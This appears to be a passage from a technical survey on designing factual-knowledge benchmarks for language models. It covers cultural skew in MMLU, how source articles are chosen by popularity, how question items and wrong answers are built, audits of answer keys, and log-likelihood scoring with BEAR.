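A category can have the right number of items and still cover mainly one part of the world. The Doge paper warns that its set leans towards the West, and Singh and colleagues measured the same problem in MMLU. They took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three people marked whether answering each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as "culturally sensitive" if at least half of them said it did.

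By this standard, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Among those that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western, 4% South Asian, 1.3% Latin American and 1.1% African. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States.

The skew is concentrated in subjects such as the humanities, where 68% of the questions were culturally sensitive, compared with about 2% in STEM. A humanities score on MMLU therefore largely measures knowledge of Western, and mostly American, material. A model could score well even if its training corpus contained almost nothing on African history.

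Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in 42 languages, using translations of the questions. In each language, they compared the ranking on all 2,850 questions with the rankings on the culturally sensitive questions and on the neutral ones. An average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, against 3.4 on the neutral ones. The researchers concluded that cultural content has a significant effect on rankings. Some of this difference would probably have appeared even without such an effect. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. There are also only 792 sensitive questions, against 2,058 neutral ones, and more than half of the sensitive questions are from the humanities.

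The mix of subjects affects accuracy. Models did better on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones, which the team attributes to the many humanities and social science questions, where models generally do well. But in a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind per language, the models did worse on the sensitive questions.

Builders can reduce the skew by adding region to their quotas, but the number of items grows quickly. Twelve categories and six world regions make 72 combinations, and 150 items for each would come to 10,800. Spreading 1,800 items over the same combinations would leave only 25 in each. Builders would need fewer items if they labeled every item by region, limited any one region's share of a category, and reported regional scores across all categories together. With 1,800 items, that would give 300 per region. Items in subjects such as physics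 often have no region, so they would need a separate label.

### Questions that nobody thought to ask

Even when every category is filled evenly, a fixed list of questions tests only what its designers thought to ask about. Saeed and Razniewski call this "availability bias", a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied how people rely on whatever comes to mind easily. The criticism applies to MMLU, since its "Other" group includes subjects for which its builders could not find thousands of free questions.

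For LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski let each model's output determine the subjects of its articles. GPT-5-mini first wrote an article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked terms in it as links. A program removed duplicates and terms too general for an article, and the model then wrote articles on the remaining terms. Repeating this produced about a million articles. A DeepSeek model and a Llama model each wrote about 120,000 from the same starting point.

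To measure accuracy, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles. Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 of them. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with the Wikipedia page. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. The share of supported claims fell from 94.0% in articles one link away from Vannevar Bush to 56.0% in those six links away, but the share of contradicted claims never rose above 2%.

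The 68.4% figure for LLMpedia is not directly comparable with MMLU scores above 90%, because a wrong answer on MMLU is an error, while most of the unsupported claims in LLMpedia are neither confirmed nor refuted. Those claims may be obscure truths or plausible inventions, so the results are much better evidence of gaps in the tests than of errors by the models.

Open-ended output is also harder to compare. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three models' encyclopedias. On a sample of these shared subjects, the share of supported claims was 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, 85.8% for DeepSeek and 79.1% for Llama. On separate samples from each model's own encyclopedia, the figures were 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%. GPT-5-mini's lead over DeepSeek was smaller on the separate samples (1.0 points rather than 2.8), while its lead over Llama was larger (14.1 points rather than 9.5). These differences may reflect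 the models' knowledge, their choice of subjects or Wikipedia's coverage. Comparing the models only on shared subjects is fairer, but it again limits the test to a fixed list.

Verification is harder as well. Multiple-choice answers can be checked against a key, but LLMpedia relies on a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to judge claims. A human annotator checked 99 of the model's Wikipedia-based verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with roughly nine in ten of the "supported" and "insufficient" ones. But the annotator counted only 24 claims as refuted, and so disagreed with at least 9 of the model's 33 "refuted" verdicts.

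A developer could combine the methods by looking for subjects in the model's free output that no category covers, and then writing checked questions about them. This would widen the test only to subjects that the model brings up. Saeed and Razniewski caution that a model may have learned a fact even if it leaves it out of an article. Free writing also cannot reliably reveal the gaps that matter most to someone assembling a corpus, because a model that has learned nothing about a subject may never mention it.

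## Choosing source articles: featured articles, popularity and rare facts

A quota sets how many items a category gets, but not how well known their subjects are. A set of 150 history items could cover Napoleon and the Roman Empire or forgotten county officials, and the same model would get very different scores. Test builders determine how well known the subjects are when they choose the source articles, so this choice largely defines what "general knowledge" means in a test.

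### What different selection rules pick

Articles drawn at random from an encyclopedia are mostly about obscure subjects. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) reports one month's page views for Wikipedia's 5.8 million articles. Half of the articles had fewer than 42 views and 90% had fewer than 894, while the 1,550 most visited drew a tenth of all views. The most common topics were biography, with 1.7 million articles, and sports, with 1.4 million (one article can have several topics), so a random sample would probably include many little-known athletes.

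Selecting articles by page views brings in better-known subjects but changes the mix of topics. According to *Query for Architecture, Click through Military* (2018), film and television accounted for 7.5% of Wikipedia's articles and 32% of its views. The most viewed articles of all time, listed in *Wikipedia turns 25* (2026), are mainly about countries, wars, popular culture and public figures. Some views also have little to do with interest in the subject. Pew Research Center, using data from December 2025, left Cleopatra out of its ranking because Google's voice assistant had used her as an example query. It also left out YouTube and Facebook, whose views Wikipedia regards as mostly accidental.

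*We Need a Woman in Music* (2022) compared several ways of ranking Wikipedia articles and found that they favoured different subjects. Page views favoured people and popular culture, while the "vital articles", Wikipedia editors' list of the most important subjects, favoured core topics such as anthropology, philosophy and science. A ranking based on links between articles put countries unusually high, perhaps because bots had linked millions of articles about towns to their countries. Test builders can also rank subjects by the number of language editions that cover them, which makes the choice depend less on English-speaking readers.

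For the encyclopedic part of WikiWebFacts, Yandex chose Russian-language online encyclopedia articles that often appeared in its search results. A language model extracted facts from them and wrote questions, and human annotators checked that each answer was unambiguous and agreed with the article. One question is which city the jalapeño pepper is named after (Xalapa). This method avoids obscure subjects, but it requires search data that few test builders have, and the choice of articles reflects what one company's users search for.

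The choice of audience can change which model looks most knowledgeable. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* compares six base models, which are models straight from pre-training. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super scored highest on TriviaQA, an English trivia test, with 89.8%, but it scored only 72.8% on WikiWebFacts. Yandex's model scored 79.0% on TriviaQA and 86.5% on WikiWebFacts. The language of the questions, as well as their subjects, may explain part of this reversal.

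### Featured articles in Britannica and Wikipedia

Doge takes all its facts from Britannica's featured articles. Britannica uses "featured" differently from Wikipedia, to mean the articles its editors display on the page for a subject. It does not appear to publish its criteria, but editors choosing articles for general readers are likely to pick major topics.

Featured status on Wikipedia is a mark of quality. Volunteers review each candidate for accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style, as Wikipedia's featured articles page explains, and they can later withdraw the status. The criteria don't include the subject's importance, so a thorough article on a minor warship can qualify as easily as one on the Second World War, and perhaps more easily, since there is less to cover.

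Wikipedia had 6,891 featured articles out of 7,156,710 in March 2026, or about one in 1,040, according to its list of featured articles that haven't been on the Main Page. Its featured article statistics don't break them down by subject, but other evidence shows which subjects volunteers prefer. The Signpost (2015), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, described a study comparing the quality of articles with their readership. Cricket, tropical cyclones, fungi, birds, military history and ships were among the subjects with high-quality articles and few readers. Countries, pop music, technology, religion and psychology had many readers but underdeveloped articles. Featured articles also include many biographies, and an editor writing in The Signpost (2008) had already counted 403 of them.

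In March 2026, 653 featured articles had not yet appeared on Wikipedia's Main Page, and their subjects suggest that much of this pattern persists. They included articles on birds, dinosaurs, storms, songs, video games and warships, but none listed under mathematics, chemistry, computing or medicine. Wikipedia may still have featured articles in those four categories, but any it has have already appeared on the Main Page. Still, a test builder who drew facts at random from featured articles would probably get too many about storms and warships. Quotas would correct the totals for each category, but a science category could still consist largely of birds and fungi.

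Featured status also does not guarantee accuracy. Wikipedia's editors are re-examining 4,526 featured articles that date from 2004 to 2015. By the end of 2025, they had withdrawn the status of 556 and found 322 satisfactory, and almost 4,000 were still waiting, according to The Signpost (2026). The withdrawal rate of 63% of reviewed articles is probably not typical of the rest, because reviewers may have begun with articles that looked weak. Still, a builder who uses an old featured article should check each fact against another source.

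### How popularity affects scores

Two studies from late 2022 measured how much a model's accuracy depends on how prominent a fact is. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the relevant documents in the training data. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, these were documents that mention both Dante and Florence. On TriviaQA, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, since in a check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

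Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the team tested this in two ways. People who had the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and retrained the model. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions with few. Deleting about 30% of the corpus also made the second model slightly worse in general, but that would not explain why the loss was concentrated in the well-documented questions.

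*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a measure that was easier to obtain, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions made from random Wikidata triples in 16 relations. The team tested ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least viewed subjects. A six-billion-parameter model answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so GPT-3's much larger size brought little improvement on them. Larger models improved mostly on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 views a month.

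Popularity mattered less when a model could guess the answer. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and had little relation to page views, probably because a model can often guess the country from the name. Accuracy on questions about a film's director was clearly related to page views. A category with many guessable relations can therefore score well even if its subjects are obscure.

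Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 10¹⁵. Both estimates now look far too high. The forecast assumed that training would otherwise stay the same, but the largest models of 2022 were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while Yandex's 2026 model was trained on 17.5 trillion.

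### A random sample of Wikidata

LAMA took its Wikidata facts only from subjects that have a Wikipedia page. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction. Its test, WD-KNOWN, uses the same 41 relations but samples Wikidata at random, with up to 100,000 subject-relation pairs per relation. It contains about 4 million facts, compared with 34,000 in LAMA's Wikidata portion.

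The table shows how the language model BERT did on both. The team sorted BERT's answers from most to least probable and measured the share of facts it recovered before its accuracy fell below 90%.

| Relation | LAMA | WD-KNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | .86 | .03 |
| Capital | .60 | .01 |
| Headquarters | .52 | .04 |
| Official language | .37 | .25 |
| Native language | .68 | .61 |

Rarity helps explain the result for capitals. Wikidata has some 111,000 statements about capitals, far more than there are countries, so most of them must concern provinces, districts and other small units. But part of the decline is unrelated to rarity, because nearly half the answers in WD-KNOWN are longer than one token and BERT could supply only single tokens. LAMA had left out the longer answers.

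Models that write whole phrases do not have this limitation. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 1,000 samples per relation. GPT-4 found 48% of the capitals, and 77% of the capitals it gave were correct. Averaged over 22 relations, both figures were just under 50%. GPT-4 did best on native languages, where both figures were 85%. Veseli and colleagues suspect that models often infer these from people's names.

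A random sample of Wikidata is good for estimating how much of Wikidata a model could reproduce, but it doesn't measure general knowledge well because an obscure district is as likely to be selected as France.

### Rare facts and large models

Very obscure facts are useful for comparing the largest models. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a model's size from the facts it knows. Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the test's questions into seven tiers. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. Li tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the overall score, but the gain varied greatly by tier.

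| Tier | Reference model | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 8 |
| 7 | None answers correctly | 2 |

Gains are small in tier 1 because even small models know most of the answers, and in tiers 6 and 7 because few open models of any size know the answers. The leading closed models do differ in tier 6, where GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, GPT-5 43.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 20.3%, though Li notes that recent Claude models often decline to answer, which lowers their scores. In tier 7, the best models reach only 22% to 28%.

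Some of the relationship between size and score comes from how Li built the test, since larger models define the harder tiers and Li discarded questions that broke this order. But Li used only five of the 93 models to set the tiers. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from its score, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size.

Tests for small or partly trained models therefore need articles on well-known subjects, and tests for frontier models need articles on rare ones. For this reason, Yandex uses WikiWebFacts for small models and early checkpoints, and HardMultiQA for larger models.

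HardMultiQA is harder partly because of its format. Its editors took topics from requests to Yandex's Alice AI assistant and wrote new questions, one of which asks for four rodents in order of size. A model can therefore score low because it compares items poorly or because it lacks knowledge. The six base models' scores were also no more spread out than on WikiWebFacts, with a range of 20.7 points (47.2% to 67.9%) compared with 24.1. HardMultiQA should be better at separating stronger models, whose WikiWebFacts scores bunch together near the top.

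Rare facts are harder to collect than common ones. Li asked GPT-5 to write questions at set levels of difficulty, but about 82% of them fell in the two easiest tiers regardless of the level requested. Most of the harder questions came from Wikidata and from records of computer science publications. Wikidata is less reliable on obscure subjects. When Li tried to widen the range of fact types, 33% to 46% of the obscure candidates failed a check against other web sources. Wikidata still placed Roku in a town it had left in 2019, and often named the foundry that cast a sculpture as its creator. If builders leave such errors in one category, a model that knows the right answers will appear ignorant in that category.

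### Matching popularity across categories

One category can score higher than another just because its subjects are better known. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions about well-known subjects and 30% about obscure ones, in both sport and religion. If well-known subjects make up four-fifths of the sport items but only one-fifth of the religion items, the model will score 70% in sport and 40% in religion. A developer might then look for religious texts to add to the corpus, even though it has no particular shortage of them.

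Builders can prevent this by giving every category the same mix of popularity. Page views seem to be a better measure of popularity for this purpose than the number of language editions. Across 557 of Li's questions, the number of editions had a correlation of 0.50 with the share of models that answered correctly. Li also had English Wikipedia page views for 78 of these questions, and their correlation with that share was 0.77. The sample of 78 is small, and English page views would be less suitable for a test in Russian or Hindi.

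Popular subjects also have obscure facts. Among subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions, models recalled names 73% of the time but founding or opening years only 47% of the time. For subjects in one to five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Recall of founding years also varied by kind of subject. It was about 20 points higher for journals than their number of language editions would suggest, and 31 points lower for towns and other places. Li attributes this to citations, which always repeat a journal's name and often a date, whereas a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its article. Models could therefore score poorly on a geography category full of founding dates even if its page views matched those of every other category.

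For a test with 150 items per category, the matching could work as follows.

1. Find the Wikipedia article on each candidate fact's subject and take its median monthly page views over a year. The median limits the effect of a brief surge in the news. Exclude articles with known artificial traffic.
2. Use the same bands for every category, such as fewer than 1,000 views a month, 1,000 to 10,000, and more than 10,000.
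3. Draw 50 facts at random from each band in each category.
4. Keep the proportions of names, dates, places and other types of answer similar across categories.
5. Report the score for each band as well as for each category. One category's 50 items in a band have a margin of error of about 14 points, but 12 categories together have 600 items per band and a margin of about 4.

Some categories may have too few facts in one band. Builders can then keep the uneven numbers and correct the score afterwards:

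S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the model's accuracies in the three bands of a category. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and are the same for every category. The example of sport and religion has only two bands, and weighting each by one half gives both categories a weighted accuracy of 55%.

Matching facts by how many documents in the model's training corpus mention both the subject and the answer would hide the gaps that a diagnostic test is supposed to find. If the corpus contained little African history, the builders would compare those facts with equally rare facts in other categories, and African history would look no worse than the rest. Counting documents in another corpus would not help much, because the five corpora that Kandpal and colleagues compared covered much the same facts well, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Page views measure readers'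 interest, so a subject that interests readers but is scarce in the corpus can still show up as a low score. Page views are probably only a rough guide for the rarest facts, though, because Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, counting documents that mentioned only the subject no longer predicted accuracy.

The correction also works on existing tests. A researcher could look up page views for the subjects of Doge's 1,800 items, reweight the results and see how much of Geography's lead over Health & Medicine remains.

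## Writing the question and choosing the wrong answers

Encyclopedia writers assume that readers have just read the preceding sentence, so few of their sentences can become test questions unchanged. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical passage about the judge Gaven Donne, who became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. After his term, "he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985", and a question based on that clause would need to replace "he" with his name.

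### From a sentence to an item

A builder could turn the passage into an item as follows.

1. Extract one fact. The quoted words contain two, one about Nauru and one about Tuvalu. The builder might take (Gaven Donne, became Chief Justice of, Nauru).
2. Remove ambiguity. "He" means nothing outside the passage, and the surname alone suggests the poet John Donne, so the item needs the full name.
3. Fix the date. "The Chief Justice of Nauru is ___" gets a new answer with every appointment, while "In 1985, Gaven Donne became Chief Justice of ___" stays true. The year also rules out any country where he held the post at another time.
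4. Choose wrong answers of the same kind, such as the Cook Islands, Kiribati and Tonga. The Cook Islands are tempting because Donne worked there. Tuvalu must stay out, since it is also correct.
5. Remove grammatical clues. "Cook Islands" needs "the" and "Nauru" does not, so a model might reject the bare name on grammar alone. Putting "the" inside that option solves the problem.
6. Check that only one option is correct by looking up each wrong answer, with Donne's name and the year, in a second source.
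7. Write other wordings, such as "The country where Gaven Donne became Chief Justice in 1985 is ___", and read each one with every option inserted.

For the third step, builders need to know which kinds of fact change. *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors*, from the French telecoms company Orange, uses a dataset of real changes between copies of Wikidata from different dates. Relations that appear often in that dataset need a date or should be left out.

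The last step matters because a model may answer correctly for only one wording of a fact. Wiland and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on capitals dropped by about 80% when a sentence about the seat of government replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]". For Doge, Kocijan and colleagues found 735 items where a synonym could replace the relation, 129 where one could replace an entity, and 863 that were easy to reverse. They compared the correct answer's rank in each original item with its rank in the reworded version. The average change was always less than one place for synonyms and less than half a place for reversals, so the new wordings were about as hard as the old ones overall. Large changes on individual items therefore point to inconsistency in the model.

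### Flaws in LAMA's items

Researchers have found several ways to score well on LAMA without knowing the facts. In the relation that links a place to its continent, Antarctica is the correct answer 72% of the time, because Wikidata has entries for many small islands near Antarctica, such as Brooklyn Island, and random sampling included them. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) report in *KAMEL* that even models with random starting weights and no pre-training reached 21% on LAMA, about two-thirds of BERT's score, after training on a separate set of similar facts.

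Names can also reveal answers. A model needs no knowledge of the company to guess that Apple makes the Apple Watch. Kalo and Fichtel removed such facts from their test, KAMEL, by checking whether the full answer appears as whole words in the subject's name. This excludes (Kenya national rugby league team, sport, rugby league) but keeps (irrational number, opposite of, rational number). Such a filter also misses less direct clues, such as a person's name that suggests their native language.

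Other flaws lower scores. LAMA accepts only Poland as a country that borders Germany, so a model that answers Denmark gets the item wrong. A model can also lose credit for answering that Barack Obama speaks Indonesian, because the key lists only English. KAMEL accepts up to ten correct answers per question and alternative names for each, such as "USA" for the United States of America. The best model's F1 score was 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. Only part of that gap can be due to LAMA's flaws, since KAMEL also has rarer subjects, longer answers and numbers.

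### BEAR's dataset

Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to avoid these problems. Two researchers independently reviewed KAMEL's 234 relations and together kept 78. They dropped relations that change over time, such as a person's residence, and those for which Wikidata often lists only some of the correct answers, such as the materials an object is made of. They also dropped relations with subjects too varied for one sentence pattern, and those with too few facts to balance.

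The researchers then removed subjects whose names resembled the answer, using word overlap and approximate spelling matches. GPT-4 flagged answers of the wrong type, such as "president" where the other answers were names of heads of government, and they decided how to handle each case. Finally, they sampled the facts so that every answer within a relation was correct equally often. This produced 40,916 items.

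The standard version of BEAR is smaller, with 7,731 items in 60 relations. For most relations, Wiland and colleagues allowed at most 25 answers and aimed for about 150 items. They excluded entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, or about 100 a month, and usually preferred the most viewed of the remaining subjects. Each relation has three sentence patterns. Some come from LAMA and others from GPT-4, and the researchers made the final selection by hand.

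All items in a relation share one list of options, and each option is correct equally often, so no strategy that ignores the subject, such as always answering Antarctica, can beat chance.

The repairs narrow what BEAR covers. It has no relations with several correct answers per subject, so it cannot test whether a model knows which countries share a border, and it leaves out most facts that change. It also groups questions by relation rather than by area of knowledge. A developer who wanted a score for science or sport would have to assign the relations to categories, and a relation such as place of birth would belong to many.

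### Three sources of wrong answers

Doge, BEAR and FACTOR, the test that Muhlgay and colleagues built, get their wrong answers in different ways.

| Test | Source of the wrong answers | Options per item | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doge | The same article, or others in its subcategory | 10 | 10% |
| BEAR | Correct answers to other items in the same relation | 5 to 60 | 4.7% |
| FACTOR | False versions of a sentence, written by a language model | 4 | 25% |

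To build a FACTOR (Factual Assessment via Corpus Transformation) question, a program picks one sentence from a document and keeps all the text before it as context. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, then plans small edits that would make the sentence false and writes out the altered versions. A second model discards versions that do not seem to contradict the original, and a third discards those that read badly. The program keeps three of the remaining versions, with different types of error where possible. A model under test passes if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token.

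In the passage about Donne, a reader has to know the date to reject the change from 1985 to 1987, but can reject the change from "he" to "she" from the earlier text alone. FACTOR scores therefore measure both knowledge and the ability to follow a text.

Muhlgay and colleagues checked 414 false versions from their Wikipedia set by hand. Of these, 97.6% contained a false claim, 94.0% were fluent and 87.4% were self-consistent. A version in which a couple marries in 2010 and divorces in 2009 is not self-consistent, so a model can reject it by logic alone. The other 2.4% contained no false claim. Each item has three false versions, so if these failures are independent, about 7% of items have at least one "wrong" answer that contains no false claim.

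Machine-written options can be strong, though. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, includes wrong answers that people marked in advance as the most tempting, most of them written by a language model. The paper reports that these wrong answers beat the correct answer about two-thirds of the time when likelihood decided the choice. This suggests that people can judge the strength of a wrong answer before any model is tested.

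### Why difficulty varies between categories

The method of choosing wrong answers can make one category easier than another, even when the facts are equally well known. In Doge, an item about baseball might have ten baseball players as options, while one from a broader subcategory might mix people, places and treaties. Suppose a model has learned half the facts in each category and otherwise picks at random among the options that fit the question. It will score 55% if ten options fit and 75% if only two do.

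BEAR keeps the answer options similar within a relation, but the number of options varies between relations. Random guessing scores 20% with five options and 4% with 25, so categories made from different relations would have different chance scores. In FACTOR, the kinds of edit used to make false versions vary with the text. Changes to the verb made up 25.4% of the false versions in the Wikipedia set and 47.1% in a set of expert answers, while changes to times, places and similar details made up 24.2% and 7.1% respectively. The best scores among the models tested were 58% on Wikipedia, 68% on news and 56% on expert answers. Some of the differences between these scores may come from the edits rather than the models' knowledge.

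Builders can reduce the problem by giving every question the same number of options and having people count how many of them fit the question. They should also record which wrong answer each model picks. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) reports that this gives about twice as much statistical information about a model's ability as recording only right or wrong. An option that no model ever picks probably adds no difficulty and needs replacing.

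### Testing with the question hidden

One simple check is to show a model the options without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models this way on three benchmarks in *Artifacts or Abduction*. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer letter. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models had memorised the tests. Llama 2 scored highest on HellaSwag, at 58.5% with four options. Only HellaSwag had human-written correct answers and machine-written wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

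In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 newer models only the answer options, without the question. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes used trivial clues but more often recalled facts, eliminated options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model inferred a question on ARC and then chose correctly, its question matched the real one 83% of the time. A model that infers the question still has to know the answer, so a high score without the question does not prove that the items are bad.

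Some items can clearly be answered from the options alone. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the item wrong.

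A stricter version of the check trains a model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model this way and tested it on the options from questions left out of its training. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score 10%. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong answers. Without this training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options. The 41% is evidence of how many clues the options contain, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary model uses them when it can also see the question.

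One such clue is prominence. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, Paris is a good guess. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how much Wikipedia text relates to each option in three sets of science questions. Always picking the most prominent option beat random guessing by up to 9 percentage points. Wrong answers written by language models often showed a similar pattern to those written by people, so having a model write them would not necessarily help. Builders can choose wrong answers that are about as prominent as the correct one.

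For models that reason before answering, it also matters whether they see the options before they reason. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance if the models could reason only before they saw the options.

A diagnostic set needs a separate hidden-question score for every category, because clues may be common in some categories and rare in others.

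### Auditing the answer key

People still need to read the questions carefully, because a wrong answer key can make a model fail an item. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts reviewed 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether it matched the key. Where possible, they also traced the question to its source. The resulting set, MMLU-Redux, has 5,700 questions. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, but the rate varies greatly by subject.

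| Subject | Faulty questions per 100 | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | Wrong key (33) |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | Unclear question (14) |
| College chemistry | 25 | Wrong key (21) |
| Professional law | 18 | Several correct answers (11) |
| Human sexuality | 17 | Unclear question (11) |
| Formal logic | 13 | Several correct answers (9) |
| Philosophy, high school geography and seven others | 0 | None |

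Many faults in MMLU came from copying questions from other sources. In college chemistry, for example, part of a long question sometimes became the first option, and the last option was lost. The law questions often omit that United States law applies.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions but 91% on the 43 without faults, so most of its apparent weakness in virology came from faulty questions.

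Some of the other corrected scores cannot be right. Gema and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 91% on all 131 human sexuality questions and 43% on the 83 without errors. That would mean it got about 12 questions wrong in the full set but about 47 wrong in a subset of it, so the changes in ranking they report for this subject are unreliable.

Language models can help audit a test set, but their verdicts need checking. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had models apply 19 rules for writing exam questions to 12 benchmarks, and compared some benchmarks with their revised versions. The models flagged 10% of MMLU's questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro's for having an option marked wrong that was also correct. In one MMLU-Pro question about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct answer is given as "zero", but a machine-written wrong answer, "does not change",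 means the same thing. The human reviewers of MMLU-Redux put the share of MMLU questions with several correct answers at only about 1.5%, so the models probably flag too many. The increase from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is more believable than either percentage.

*BenchMarker* also used three models to repair flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two writing errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new error in more than half of the questions. Rewritten questions therefore need the same checks as new ones.

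## Scoring a model's answers

Testers also need a rule that turns a model's output into a score. A model straight from pre-training may respond to a question by writing another question, because it has learned only to continue text. But it can assign a probability to any sentence, so testers can use those probabilities to score the model instead of asking it to answer.

### Ranking options by log-likelihood

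For BEAR's item on the capital of Uganda, the method of Wiland and colleagues works as follows.

1. Insert each option into the sentence pattern, which gives four sentences such as "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu."
2. Run the model on each sentence and record the probability it gives to each token after the tokens before it.
3. Add the logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-likelihood of the sentence: log p(sentence) = Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).
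4. Sort the sentences by log-likelihood. The one with Kampala comes first.

Summing the log-probabilities of the tokens allows options to have different numbers of tokens. If a model splits "Kampala" into "Kamp" and "ala" and gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95, the name adds −3.91 − 0.05 = −3.96 to its total. The opening words, "The capital of Uganda is", add the same amount to all four totals, so they do not affect the ranking. In a pattern such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the words after the option also matter, because their probabilities depend on the option.

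Converting the four scores (−6.2, −7.1, −8.4 and −9.8) back into probabilities and dividing each by their total gives Kampala 65%, Bandar Seri Begawan 26%, Thimphu 7% and Buenos Aires 2%. *LM-PUB-QUIZ* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2025) uses such shares to find answers that a model favours whatever the subject. In BEAR's questions about which continent a place is on, each continent is the correct answer equally often, so a perfect model would give each the same average share. GPT-2 answered 62% of these questions correctly and favoured Europe. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, answered 45% correctly and favoured South America and Antarctica. Mistral-7B also favoured Europe, but only slightly, because it answered 98% correctly.

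BERT and similar models fill in hidden words, so they have no left-to-right probabilities to add. Testers use a pseudo-log-likelihood instead. They hide each token in turn, record the log-probability the model gives it, and add up the results. The simple version overrates long words. If a model splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", the last piece is almost certain once the other two are visible. Wiland and colleagues therefore also hide any later pieces of the same word. The method needs one run of the model for each token in the sentence.

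### BEAR's findings

Wiland and colleagues also tried averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them, but this lowered accuracy. Averaging favours words with many predictable pieces. If the three pieces of "souvenir" score −9, −1 and 0, and the single token "gift" scores −5, the sum correctly makes "gift" more probable (−5 against −10), but the average favours "souvenir" (−3.3 against −5). Scoring only the answer's tokens takes less computing time on masked models, but it also lowered accuracy significantly.

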